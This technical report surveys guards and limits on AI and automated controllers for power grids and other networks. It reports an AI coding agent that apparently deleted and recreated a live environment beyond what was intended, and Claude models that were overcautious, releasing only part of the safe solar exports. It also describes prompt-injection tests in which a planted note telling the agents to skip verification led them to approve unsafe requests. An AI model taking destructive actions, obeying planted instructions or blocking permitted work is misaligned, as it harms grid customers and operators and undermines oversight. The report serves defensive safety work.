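NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), now governs these schemes. It received federal approval in 2017. Before a new or modified scheme enters service, its owner must send the design to the regional reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it. The owner must resolve any reliability problems before the coordinator approves the scheme.

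At least every five years, grid planners must check whether a remedial action scheme still does its job and whether it conflicts with other automatic equipment. They must also check that if one faulty component set the scheme off by mistake, the grid would remain stable without a cascade, and equipment and voltages would stay within their limits. Nor can one broken component be allowed to stop the scheme from protecting the grid when needed. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015), an earlier draft, explains in a note that the assessment is repeated because later changes to the grid can alter a scheme's effects.

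After a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, its owner has 120 days to help analyse the event and look for unintended effects. Schemes in the standard's "limited impact" class need functional tests every twelve years instead of six. To qualify, a scheme must be unable to contribute to a cascade or voltage collapse by acting wrongly or by failing to act. A designer could use the same definition to decide which AI controllers need less scrutiny.

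Judging by the 2012 simulation, the San Onofre scheme would probably have failed the assessment for accidental operation. But the standard is a weaker safeguard for AI controllers, because it assumes that a scheme has a fixed response and that mistakes come from a faulty component. A learned controller can send a harmful command even when all its components are working. An assessor could adapt the test by replacing the scheme's accidental operation with the worst sequence of commands that the controller's limits permit.

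The standard would also make frequent updates difficult, because it treats any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting existing errors as a modification that needs approval. If a supplier released a new version every month, one review would rarely finish before the next began, so the operator would have to choose between fewer updates and a lighter review.

The San Onofre scheme went unstudied because of how it was classified. A battery controller sold as a trading tool could go unstudied for the same reason, even though it can change the grid's balance by almost four times as much power.

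### Quantilizers

Caps on power or switching protect the network only against changes the designer thought to measure. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit, on how far a system can depart from behaviour that people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea.

A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the commands that experienced operators choose in a given situation. It ranks the actions by how well they should achieve the objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how often the trusted operators would choose it. If they choose action a with probability γ(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most γ(a)/q. For any cost that can't be negative, it follows that

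expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of trusted behaviour

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or why, so the bound also covers failures nobody has listed. The system will never choose an action that the trusted operators would never take, however well that action scores. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee on harm achieves a better expected result on the objective.

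The factor 1/q can make the bound too loose to offer any protection when a controller makes many decisions. If trusted behaviour causes serious harm once in a million decisions and q is 0.01, the bound is one in 10,000 per decision. A controller that makes one decision a day, such as choosing tomorrow's battery schedule, would then cause an average of no more than one serious failure in about 27 years. At 10,000 decisions a day, the same bound allows an average of one serious failure every day.

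To bring the bound down to one failure in ten years at that speed, the operator would need trusted behaviour that fails less than once in 3.65 billion decisions. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes about 11 billion decisions without a failure, or 3,000 years of records. The operator could instead raise q to 0.5, which would limit the risk to twice that of trusted behaviour. But the controller would then choose from the better half of ordinary actions and might not improve much on the staff.

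Repeated decisions create a further problem when the harm comes from a combination of commands. Suppose operators choose a particular 500-megawatt battery command 1% of the time, independently of their earlier choices. If that command ranks highest, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 may choose it every time. The chance of operators sending it seven times in a row is one in 100 trillion, but the quantilizer would be certain to do so. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows how to calculate the policy efficiently, but it assumes that each decision does harm independently of the others. The battery commands don't fit that assumption, since the seventh does harm only because of the six before it.

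The bound also depends on the trusted behaviour being safe. A quantilizer that learned from the Spanish operators' records could reconnect lines and raise the voltage, as happened before the 2025 blackout, up to 1/q times as often as the operators did. A quantilizer makes more sense for slow decisions with a long record of good human choices, and even then alongside a fixed cap on the total.

### The Amazon outage of December 2025

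Written limits on a controller have little effect if its account has permission to exceed them. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported such a case at Amazon's cloud division. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a customer system the previous December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The agent reportedly had the same permissions as the engineers, who didn't need a second person's approval for the change.

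Amazon rejects this explanation. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a badly configured role that gave broader access than intended, and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of the company's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, a claim Amazon calls entirely false.

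Neither account comes from an independent investigation, so exactly what the agent decided is hard to establish. But the two sides disagree mainly about blame. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said the staff member had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

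Amazon's defence supports the worst-sequence rule. If any tool with that role could have interrupted the service, the role was too broad. A designer who considered only how an agent would probably fix a fault might never list deleting the whole environment, but anyone who read the role's permissions could find that command. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so the operator of a grid agent should also check who can turn off such a default.

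The case says little about whether AI agents make more mistakes than engineers. Amazon says that it has seen no evidence that they do.

### When limits cause harm

Limits can also make an emergency worse. In the 2011 blackout, two transformers in California's Coachella Valley had relays that would disconnect them at 127% of their normal rating. When the Arizona line tripped, their load rose to 130%, and both disconnected in less than 40 seconds. Their owner, the Imperial Irrigation District, had chosen a cautious setting because the transformers were rare and expensive. FERC and NERC found that the district's staff might have had time to prevent the cascade if the district had followed the standard for major transformers, which requires a setting of at least 150%.

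Imperial had meant to use an even tighter setting of 120% for a third transformer but had entered 207% by mistake. It corrected the setting after the blackout, and the investigators thought the correction increased the risk of another cascade. Tight limits also hindered the recovery in Yuma, Arizona, where two transformers disconnected below the emergency rating that staff were relying on. A designer therefore has to study what happens when a limit takes effect, and the operator's staff need to know where the limits are.

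The cap on the battery fleet has a similar drawback. If a 3,000-megawatt plant trips, the batteries might be able to replace all of its output within a second or so, but the cap limits them to 1,000 megawatts. Slower reserves have to supply the other 2,000, and if they are too slow, automatic equipment disconnects customers.

Whether the cap is worth keeping despite this drawback depends on how often the controller would misuse a larger allowance. Suppose removing the cap would prevent the disconnection of 2,000 megawatts of customers once every five years, an average of 400 megawatts a year, but an uncapped controller would eventually black out the whole grid, which serves 50,000 megawatts. If it did so once in 200 years, the average loss would be 250 megawatts a year and removing the cap would look sensible, but if it did so once in 100 years, the average loss would be 500 megawatts a year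 and the cap would be worth keeping.

The two options are equal if the controller causes one blackout every 125 years. To show with 95% confidence that the controller is safer than that, the operator would need 375 years of operation without a failure. If a blackout of the whole grid also costs more per megawatt, the case for keeping some cap is stronger than it appears from these averages.

The designer can recover much of the lost benefit with a narrow exception. While the frequency is low, the batteries could discharge beyond the cap, but only by as much as the grid needs to restore its balance. The controller would have no extra authority to charge them, because charging would make the shortage worse. A false measurement could trigger the exception, as one triggered MCAS, so at least two independent frequency meters should have to agree before the exception applies. The extra authority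 should end once the frequency recovers, and the batteries should then return gradually to their schedule.

An exception like this needs its own analysis of the worst sequence of commands it would allow, because it gives the controller more authority. If the designer doesn't provide an exception, control-room staff may have to decide during an emergency whether to lift the cap altogether, with no time to study what the controller could then do.

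## Checking each command before it takes effect

A fixed cap does not change with conditions on the network. Charging 100 megawatts of batteries in one district may be harmless at three in the morning but overload a line at six in the evening, and a cap either permits it at both times or forbids it at both. A guard checks each command against current conditions, so it can permit the charging at three and block it at six.

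When the controller proposes a command, the guard uses the latest measurements to predict the state the command would produce. It then checks whether that state is in the safe set, the network states that the designer has defined as acceptable. If so, the guard lets the command through; otherwise, it blocks the command or sends a safer one. Like a fixed limit, the guard works regardless of why the controller proposed the command, provided the controller has no other route to the equipment.

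An operator with a digital twin can already estimate what an action will do. But as Belter and Głąbowski point out, that estimate doesn't determine whether to allow the action. The operator still needs a rule for deciding that, and engineers have developed three main designs.

### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues, pairs an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple backup that engineers trust. A monitor watches the system and gives control to the backup when the system is close to violating a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

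The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose a hospital's batteries must never fall below 20% charge. The advanced controller can drain them by at most 1% a minute, and the backup needs five minutes to start a diesel generator. The monitor has to switch at 25%, or at 26% if it checks the charge only once a minute.

On a real network, that threshold is much harder to work out. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives it automatically from a mathematical proof that the backup stays within safe states. The researchers tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid, with a neural network as the advanced controller. They report that the microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network.

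Some good backups are too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs. In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control forever once it takes over, so the operator loses all the benefit of the advanced controller after a single false alarm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to switch back and to retrain the advanced controller after a mistake.

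### Shields: blocking or replacing one action

A shield leaves the controller in charge and intervenes only in individual actions. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in the Grid2Op simulator. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed 98% of its capacity, in which case the controller does nothing for that step. A more elaborate version looks for the safe action closest to the one proposed.

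In one test, the controller had to keep a small grid running for 200 steps after the grid lost a line. Malik also tried a two-level controller, whose learned part picks from a short list of changes to the grid's layout.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
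| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the learned controller's survival time, but lines reached 114% on average despite the shield's 98% limit. A likely reason is that losing the line had already caused an overload, which doing nothing could not relieve. A shield that only blocks commands can stop the controller from making things worse, but it can't bring a grid back into the safe set.

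These results are weak evidence about how well shields work in general. On a much larger grid without a forced outage, the learned controller alone did about as well as the full system, with a peak loading of 88% compared with 87%. The paper is also an unfinished draft whose figures are still placeholders.

### Control barrier functions

A yes-or-no check at the edge of the safe set can come too late if the network is already moving fast towards it. A control barrier function limits the speed of approach. The designer chooses a function h of the network's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the guard then enforces

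dh/dt ≥ −a h

where a is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀, the condition keeps it at or above h₀e^(−at), which never reaches zero.

For a grid that runs at 60 hertz and must not fall below 59.93, the designer can set h = f − 59.93, where f is the frequency. With a equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes

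df/dt ≥ −(f − 59.93)

Suppose a power plant trips and leaves the grid 500 megawatts short, and every 100 megawatts of shortage makes the frequency fall by 0.02 hertz per second. The frequency then falls by 0.1 hertz per second. Ignoring the response of other plants, the batteries have to supply 500 megawatts to stop the fall.

| Frequency | Fastest permitted fall | Minimum battery output |
|---|---|---|
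| 60.00 Hz | 0.07 Hz per second | 150 MW |
| 59.97 Hz | 0.04 Hz per second | 300 MW |
| 59.95 Hz | 0.02 Hz per second | 400 MW |
| 59.93 Hz | 0 | 500 MW |

If the controller commands 350 megawatts when the frequency is 59.97 hertz, the guard passes the command unchanged. If the frequency is 59.95 hertz, the guard raises the same command to 400 megawatts, the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

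The guarantee fails if the batteries can't deliver the required power. If they can supply at most 450 megawatts, they can no longer meet the condition once the frequency drops below 59.94 hertz. The frequency then keeps falling at 0.01 hertz per second and crosses the limit a second later.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, found the same weakness in a detailed simulation of a standard grid with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators or customers connect. They added a barrier filter to the inverters at five buses and then suddenly raised demand by 525 megawatts. Without the filters, the frequency at several inverters fell more than 0.07 hertz below normal. With them, the frequency stayed within that limit everywhere until the researchers capped the inverters' power, when it fell too far at one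 location.

The filter also has to react quickly. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese saw no violations with filter time constants up to about 0.012 seconds, but slower filters let the frequency cross the limit. Violations appeared sooner in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model they used for the design. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) notes that calculating how fast the frequency is changing amplifies measurement noise. Smoothing the signal reduces the noise but adds delay.

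These filters correct the inverters' ordinary response and were not used to restrain an AI controller. *Power System CBFs* (2026) extends the approach to voltage and combines the filter with an advance check of which states the grid could reach.

### TwinGridShield

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a guard built specifically for AI agents that send commands to a power grid. An agent can change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers or do nothing. The agent has no direct access to the equipment, so every command must go through the guard.

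With x as the grid's current state, a as the proposed command, f̂ as the guard's model of the grid and S as the safe set, the rule is

release a only if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) ∈ S

A state belongs to S if the grid stays in one piece, every line and generator is within its limits, and customer disconnections stay within set allowances, including one for critical customers. If a command fails this check, the guard does nothing to the grid, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

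Rafy tested the guard on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard model with five generators and 20 lines and transformers. The model has no suitable line ratings, so Rafy set each line's rating at 135% of its normal flow or 25 megawatts, whichever was higher. The guard predicts flows with a DC power flow calculation, a common simplification that covers active power but not voltage. Each check typically took 0.18 milliseconds.

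Half of the 1,000 trials simulated an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in the documents an agent reads. A randomized program, not a real AI agent, proposed the commands. Rafy set it to pick an unsafe command 84% of the time under attack and 6% otherwise, and it made 421 unsafe proposals in the 500 attacked trials.

| Defence | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
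|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Check that the command is well formed | 421 |
| Block text with visible signs of an attack | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The zero shows that the program follows its own rule. Rafy used the same model, measurements and limits to label a command unsafe and to decide whether to release it, so any correctly written guard would have scored zero. The 421 also reflects the program's settings and does not measure how easily an attacker can mislead an AI agent.

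In a second experiment, the guard's model differed from the simulated grid. The table shows the share of truly unsafe commands that the guard released.

| Size of the error | Load measurements wrong by up to this much | True line ratings below the model by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The rating errors all go in the same direction, so they do more damage than errors in load measurements, which partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low.

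Errors of roughly this size have occurred. White & Case's *NERC FFT Reports*, a law firm's summary of regulatory filings, describes a line that its owner had rated at 1,688 amps when site conditions allowed only 1,420, or 16% less. The line never carried more than 770 amps during that time, so the mistake did no harm. ReliabilityFirst's *FAC 003 and FAC 008 Walk Downs* (2022), from a regional body that audits American grid companies, also lists cases where equipment in the field did not match the ratings database.

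Rafy's test is harsher than a single bad record because it lowers the rating of every line at once. An error can affect every line, though, for example if the guard uses mild-weather ratings during a heatwave. The 30% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about systematic error, but not a forecast for any particular grid.

### Harms that the guard's model leaves out

A guard can block an unforeseen command only if the command would lead to a kind of harm that someone foresaw. The designer chooses the safe set and usually writes or selects the model, so the guard tends to miss hazards that the hazard analysis left out.

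TwinGridShield doesn't check voltage. Reconnecting lines raised the voltage before the Iberian blackout, and a guard with the same checks would probably have approved it, because an extra line usually reduces the load on the others. TwinGridShield also examines one command at a time and predicts only its immediate result, so it can miss problems that develop slowly and conflicts among commands that each pass the check.

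A tool that checks commands can itself have bugs. In October 2021, a maintenance command meant to assess the spare capacity of Facebook's backbone network instead took down all the network's connections, cutting off Facebook's data centres worldwide. Facebook had foreseen such mistakes and had a tool that audited commands to prevent them, but a bug stopped the tool from blocking this one (Facebook, 2021).

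A guard that uses a simple model is easier to check for bugs, but the model leaves more out. Albustami and Taha's detailed simulation includes relays and voltage but takes 15 seconds per event. That is far too slow to check a battery command every second, but it would be fast enough to check a switching plan that staff intend to carry out in ten minutes.

### Margins and independent measurements

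A safety margin is the simplest remedy for an inaccurate model. If the true line ratings may be 20% lower than the recorded ones, the guard can use 80% of each recorded rating as the limit. For the city with four 400-megawatt lines, this would lower the maximum power allowed under the N-1 rule from 1,200 megawatts to 960. The guard would then reject every command that took the city above 960 megawatts, even on days when the recorded ratings were right.

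Margins work poorly against someone who falsifies the measurements. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulates a local grid with 26 solar installations whose owners ask to export more power. Extra exports raise the voltage, which must stay below 105% of its normal value. An attacker controls the data from the solar installations and makes the voltage look lower than it is. Local grids have few other measurements that could contradict the false data, so the usual tests for bad data seldom detect it.

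Xia compared several guards on 1,654 requests that would bring the voltage close to the limit. The first column of results shows how many unsafe requests each guard approved during the attack, and the second shows how many safe requests it rejected when the data were correct.

| Guard | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
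| Same, with a 0.5% voltage margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% voltage margin | 22% | 100% |
| Same, but asks the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The last guard reads up to four smart meters that the attacker doesn't control and adds the model's predicted voltage rise to the readings. Suppose the true voltage is 104.5%, the false data make it look like 103.5%, and the request would raise it by 1.2 points. The ordinary guard predicts 104.7% and approves the request, while the guard with meters predicts 105.7% and rejects it. If a request passes, this guard first applies a quarter or half of it and compares the actual rise with the prediction.

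When the meters conflict with the other data, the guard has to rely on the meters. When Xia instead fed the same four readings into the software that estimates the state of the whole grid, the software blended them with the false data, and the readings corrected only about a sixth of the error. With both guards tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests, the one using the blended estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the one using the direct comparison approved 8%.

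Xia then designed attacks against each guard and found a gap in the one with independent meters. The attacker could report that a solar installation was already producing almost its maximum. Because the installation then appeared to have little power to add, the model predicted too small a rise, and the guard approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia closed the gap by calculating the rise from the operator's export limits instead of the reported output. Even then, an attack tailored to this guard got 20% of unsafe requests through, or 23% if the attacker could also see the meter readings.

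A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Local grids have three phases, each with its own wires, and Xia tested what happens when the records put a solar installation on the wrong phase. The ordinary guard then approved 42% of unsafe requests. The meters and trial step reduced this to 12%. This was a much smaller improvement than against false data, because the guard used the same records to work out which phase each meter was on. Two guards from different suppliers would make the same error if both used the operator's records.

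### Guards around real AI agents

Xia also tested language models, which Rafy did not. In November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 handled export requests with access to the grid model and the independent meters. Using the meters was optional, but the models did so in at least 89% of runs. They received 174 unsafe requests with falsified data, and none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit.

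Xia undid this caution just by adding a note to the data saying that verification was unnecessary. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests in full without reading any meters, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. Across these tests and those with wrong phase records, applying the guard to the agents' decisions removed seven violations and added none.

In a further experiment, the guard was an optional tool for Haiku and Sonnet. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them, and making it compulsory didn't reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations came from requests the guard had approved, mostly because phase records were wrong. A careful agent may therefore gain little from compulsory checks in normal operation, but the operator can't rely on it to stay careful when it reads a misleading document. These were small tests of one family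 of models on one simulated grid, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

### The cost of blocking good commands

All of Xia's safe requests would have brought the voltage within 1% of its limit, and the guard rejected 22% of them. Further from the limit, the meter check almost never rejects anything. If an agent sends 1,000 safe requests a day and 5% of them would bring the voltage that close, the guard will wrongly block about 11. Staff can review 11 requests properly. If the guard blocked 22% of all 1,000, staff would have to review 220 and might start approving them without looking.

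The guard can also make the agent more useful. The Claude models without a guard were so cautious that they released only 68% to 76% of the solar power that was safe to export. A simple program that relied on the grid model released 96% with the guard in place.

Refusing commands whenever the data look inconsistent can be much more disruptive. In another of Xia's tests, the records showed the wrong position for a switch. The ordinary guard detected the inconsistency and approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected every safe one, and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records.

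The designer has to decide, for each kind of command, what the guard does when it cannot determine whether the command is safe. On a solar grid, refusing an export request mostly wastes some electricity, so the guard can hold the current limit and alert a person, who has time to wait for a meter reading that may take several minutes. After a power plant trips, refusing a battery command can leave customers without power. If the battery has to respond within a second, the guard needs a fallback that engineers have already tested, such as a fixed response to the locally measured frequency.

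## Controllers that interact on a shared network

A guard that checks one command at a time can miss harm that controllers cause together. Each controller may work as its designer intended, but the network may still fail because each one changes the conditions that the others respond to.

### How correct controllers fail together

Controllers can have conflicting objectives. Suppose two of them regulate voltage at neighbouring substations, so close together that they measure the same value. The northern one has a target of 402 kilovolts and the southern one 398, and the voltage settles at 400. The northern controller keeps adding reactive power to raise the voltage, while the southern one keeps absorbing it to lower the voltage. If each changes its output by 10 megavars a minute for every kilovolt of error, after ten minutes one is supplying 200 megavars and the other is absorbing 200. No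 alarm sounds, because the voltage hasn't moved. If 200 megavars is the limit for each and the voltage then drops to 399, neither controller raises it, because the northern one has nothing left to supply and the southern one still measures a voltage above its target.

Controllers with the same objective can also cause trouble by reacting to one signal at the same time. Suppose several battery controllers measure the same shortage of power, and at each step each of them supplies another 30% of whatever shortage remains. With n controllers, every step multiplies the shortage by

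1 − 0.3n

| Controllers | Multiplier per step | What remains of a 100-megawatt shortage after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 3 MW |
| 3 | 0.1 | Almost nothing |
| 6 | −0.8 | 11 MW |
| 7 | −1.1 | 259 MW |

When the multiplier is negative, the batteries overshoot and turn the shortage into a surplus, then back into a shortage. Three controllers work better than one, but with seven the swings grow. Grid engineers avoid this with ordinary generators by giving each one a fixed share of the correction.

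Repair can add load too. For example, a management system might be able to reconnect 100 servers a second, divide that capacity equally among all requests, and abandon any attempt after 60 seconds. If 5,000 servers request reconnection at once, they all reconnect after 50 seconds. If 10,000 do, each needs 100 seconds, so every attempt times out and all 10,000 try again. The system then runs at full capacity without reconnecting any servers. Admitting 5,000 at a time would reconnect them all in 100 seconds.

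A controller can also act on stale information, such as a check that was right a minute ago.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Stale information and overloaded repair processes both contributed to an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, on 19 and 20 October 2025. The outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours in the Northern Virginia region. The only detailed account is AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

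DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Programs reach it by name, and automation maintains the record that links the name to addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan of the addresses the name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans from separate locations, so the work continues if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of names.

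Shortly before midnight, one Enactor became unusually slow. Suppose it was applying plan 100. While it kept retrying, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied plan 150 to every name. The fast Enactor then started its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. Meanwhile, the slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, reached DynamoDB's main name and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. The clean-up then deleted plan 100, and with it every address for DynamoDB. The deletion also stopped the automation from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

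The three Enactors were there to make the service more reliable, but this race could only happen because there was more than one.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's record becomes empty and new connections fail |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the problem to the record |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the record, but server management then collapses |
| 4:14 am | Engineers restrict incoming work and start restarting the management machines |
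| 5:28 am | Server management recovers, leaving a backlog of network settings |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects failing health checks |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off automatic removal of capacity |
| 1:50 pm | New virtual servers start normally again |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers turn automatic removal back on |

The server-management system holds a lease on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to confirm it every few minutes. During the first failure, leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept running, but the system could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Staff had no established procedure for this and tried several measures before restricting new work and restarting machines.

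New virtual servers then started before their network settings had arrived. Health checks, which test whether equipment is working, failed on some of them and took working equipment out of service until the next check succeeded. Repeatedly removing and restoring equipment overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed still more working capacity.

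The original fault was over in less than three hours. About four-fifths of the outage came afterwards, as other automation struggled to recover.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race and add protection against wrong plans before turning them back on. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail. Finally, it planned to test how server management recovers and to limit new work according to the length of the queue.

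### Data centres that disconnected themselves in Virginia

Amazon could inspect all the programs involved in its outage, but the controllers that interacted in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024 had different owners.

At about 7 pm, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, the line's relays disconnected it, then automatically tried to reconnect it, as they normally do because most short circuits are brief. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another fault, for a total of six in 82 seconds. The relays cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, but in that time the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

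Data centres have batteries that take over during such voltage dips. Many also have a scheme that counts the dips and typically moves the whole site to backup power if it detects three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand then disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss of demand was about 1,500 megawatts.

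The relays had cleared every fault correctly, and the data centres had protected their computers as intended. An FMEA of the line or of a data centre would have found nothing broken. An STPA could have found the problem only if the analyst had included the customers' counting schemes in the diagram. If the relays had waited another 45 seconds before the third fault, and kept the later intervals the same, no three dips would have fallen within one minute, and schemes with the typical setting would have stayed connected. NERC advises utilities to consider sensitive customers when they set these delays.

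The loss was spread across about 60 separate load points, each of which lost between 2 and 85 megawatts (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*). Grid operators had planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant but had never experienced a loss of demand on this scale. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 7% above normal. Neither rise was dangerous, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring the voltage down.

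Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports a larger loss of 1,800 megawatts in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power after another line fault, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation from PJM, the region's grid operator. Demand first dropped by 2,970 megawatts, according to preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. That drop raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused roughly another 1,100 megawatts to disconnect. As on the Iberian grid, each disconnection made conditions worse for whatever was still connected, but this time the disconnections stopped and customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

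NERC has moved slowly towards binding rules. It issued a first alert in September 2025. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC then found that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data-centre demand it evaluated would respond to a disturbance. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), which set out seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings, testing sites before they enter service and installing fault recorders. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for leaving the actions undone.

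On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft passed its final industry ballot in October. The draft would cover sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In 2024 the average load point lost about 25 megawatts, so the threshold may exclude some load points unless they belong to larger sites. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

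NERC's first standards will cover connection requirements and data for models, but will not specify which voltage dips a data centre must stay connected through. Wharton expects a standard on that in 2027. NERC's standards should therefore make data centres' responses to voltage dips easier to predict before they do much to change them. Meanwhile, PJM has asked FERC to approve its own rules, which The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* says are meant to prevent a repeat of the July event.

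### Conflicts in open radio networks

In an Open RAN mobile network, an operator can run control applications from several developers on the same base stations. Two applications conflict directly when they set the same parameter to different values, and indirectly when they change different parameters that affect the same result. For example, one application may tilt an antenna to improve coverage while another changes the signal level at which phones move to the next cell.

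Two reasonable rules can produce an endless loop. Suppose a cell has two carriers, or blocks of radio spectrum, and its traffic would fill half of one. An energy application turns one carrier off whenever the other could take all the traffic and stay less than 60% full. A capacity application turns a spare carrier on whenever the carrier in use is more than 45% full. With both carriers on, each is 25% full, so the energy application turns one off. The other is then 50% full, so the capacity application turns the first back on. If each application acts every five minutes, the carrier could switch off and on dozens of times in a night. Raising the capacity application's threshold to 70% would end the loop, but neither developer can see the other's setting.

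According to Belter and Głąbowski, most existing tools for handling conflicts between applications follow fixed rules. They may suppress one application's action, or undo a change after service has worsened. Checking every pair in advance also becomes laborious as applications are added, since ten applications make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

### Recording the assumptions behind a decision

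Belter and Głąbowski propose that the network should store each decision together with the conditions it depends on. They write a decision as

d = (a, α, δ)

where a is the action, α is the set of assumptions that make it acceptable, and δ is the set of resources and other controllers it depends on. The decision is valid at a given time only if the current state of the network satisfies α and the dependencies still match δ closely enough. An assurance layer between the controllers and the network rechecks this when conditions change.

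In one example, an energy controller decides to turn off a carrier, assuming that traffic will stay low and that no other controller needs the carrier. Before the command takes effect, another controller forecasts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The energy controller's decision was valid when made but no longer is. The layer prioritizes continuity of service over saving energy, so it changes the command to one that reduces the carrier's power but keeps it available. It could also delay the command, reject it, or reverse it if it had already taken effect.

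The assumptions are hard to obtain from a neural network or a language model, because it may not be clear what its decision depends on. Belter and Głąbowski would combine the operator's own rules, a record of network conditions at the time of the decision, partial explanations of the model's output, and its past results. When information is missing, the layer could treat a decision as valid only while the recorded conditions stay the same. Conditions on a busy network rarely stay the same, so someone would have to choose how much change to tolerate, and too low a limit would block most decisions.

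The recheck also has to be fast. Some Open RAN controllers work on cycles of 10 milliseconds to one second, and deciding on, checking and carrying out a command must all fit within one cycle. Belter and Głąbowski suggest doing only essential checks before a fast command and running deeper analysis separately. Their paper is a proposal with an invented example and no experimental results, and they acknowledge that experiments are needed to show how fast the layer would be and how well it would scale.

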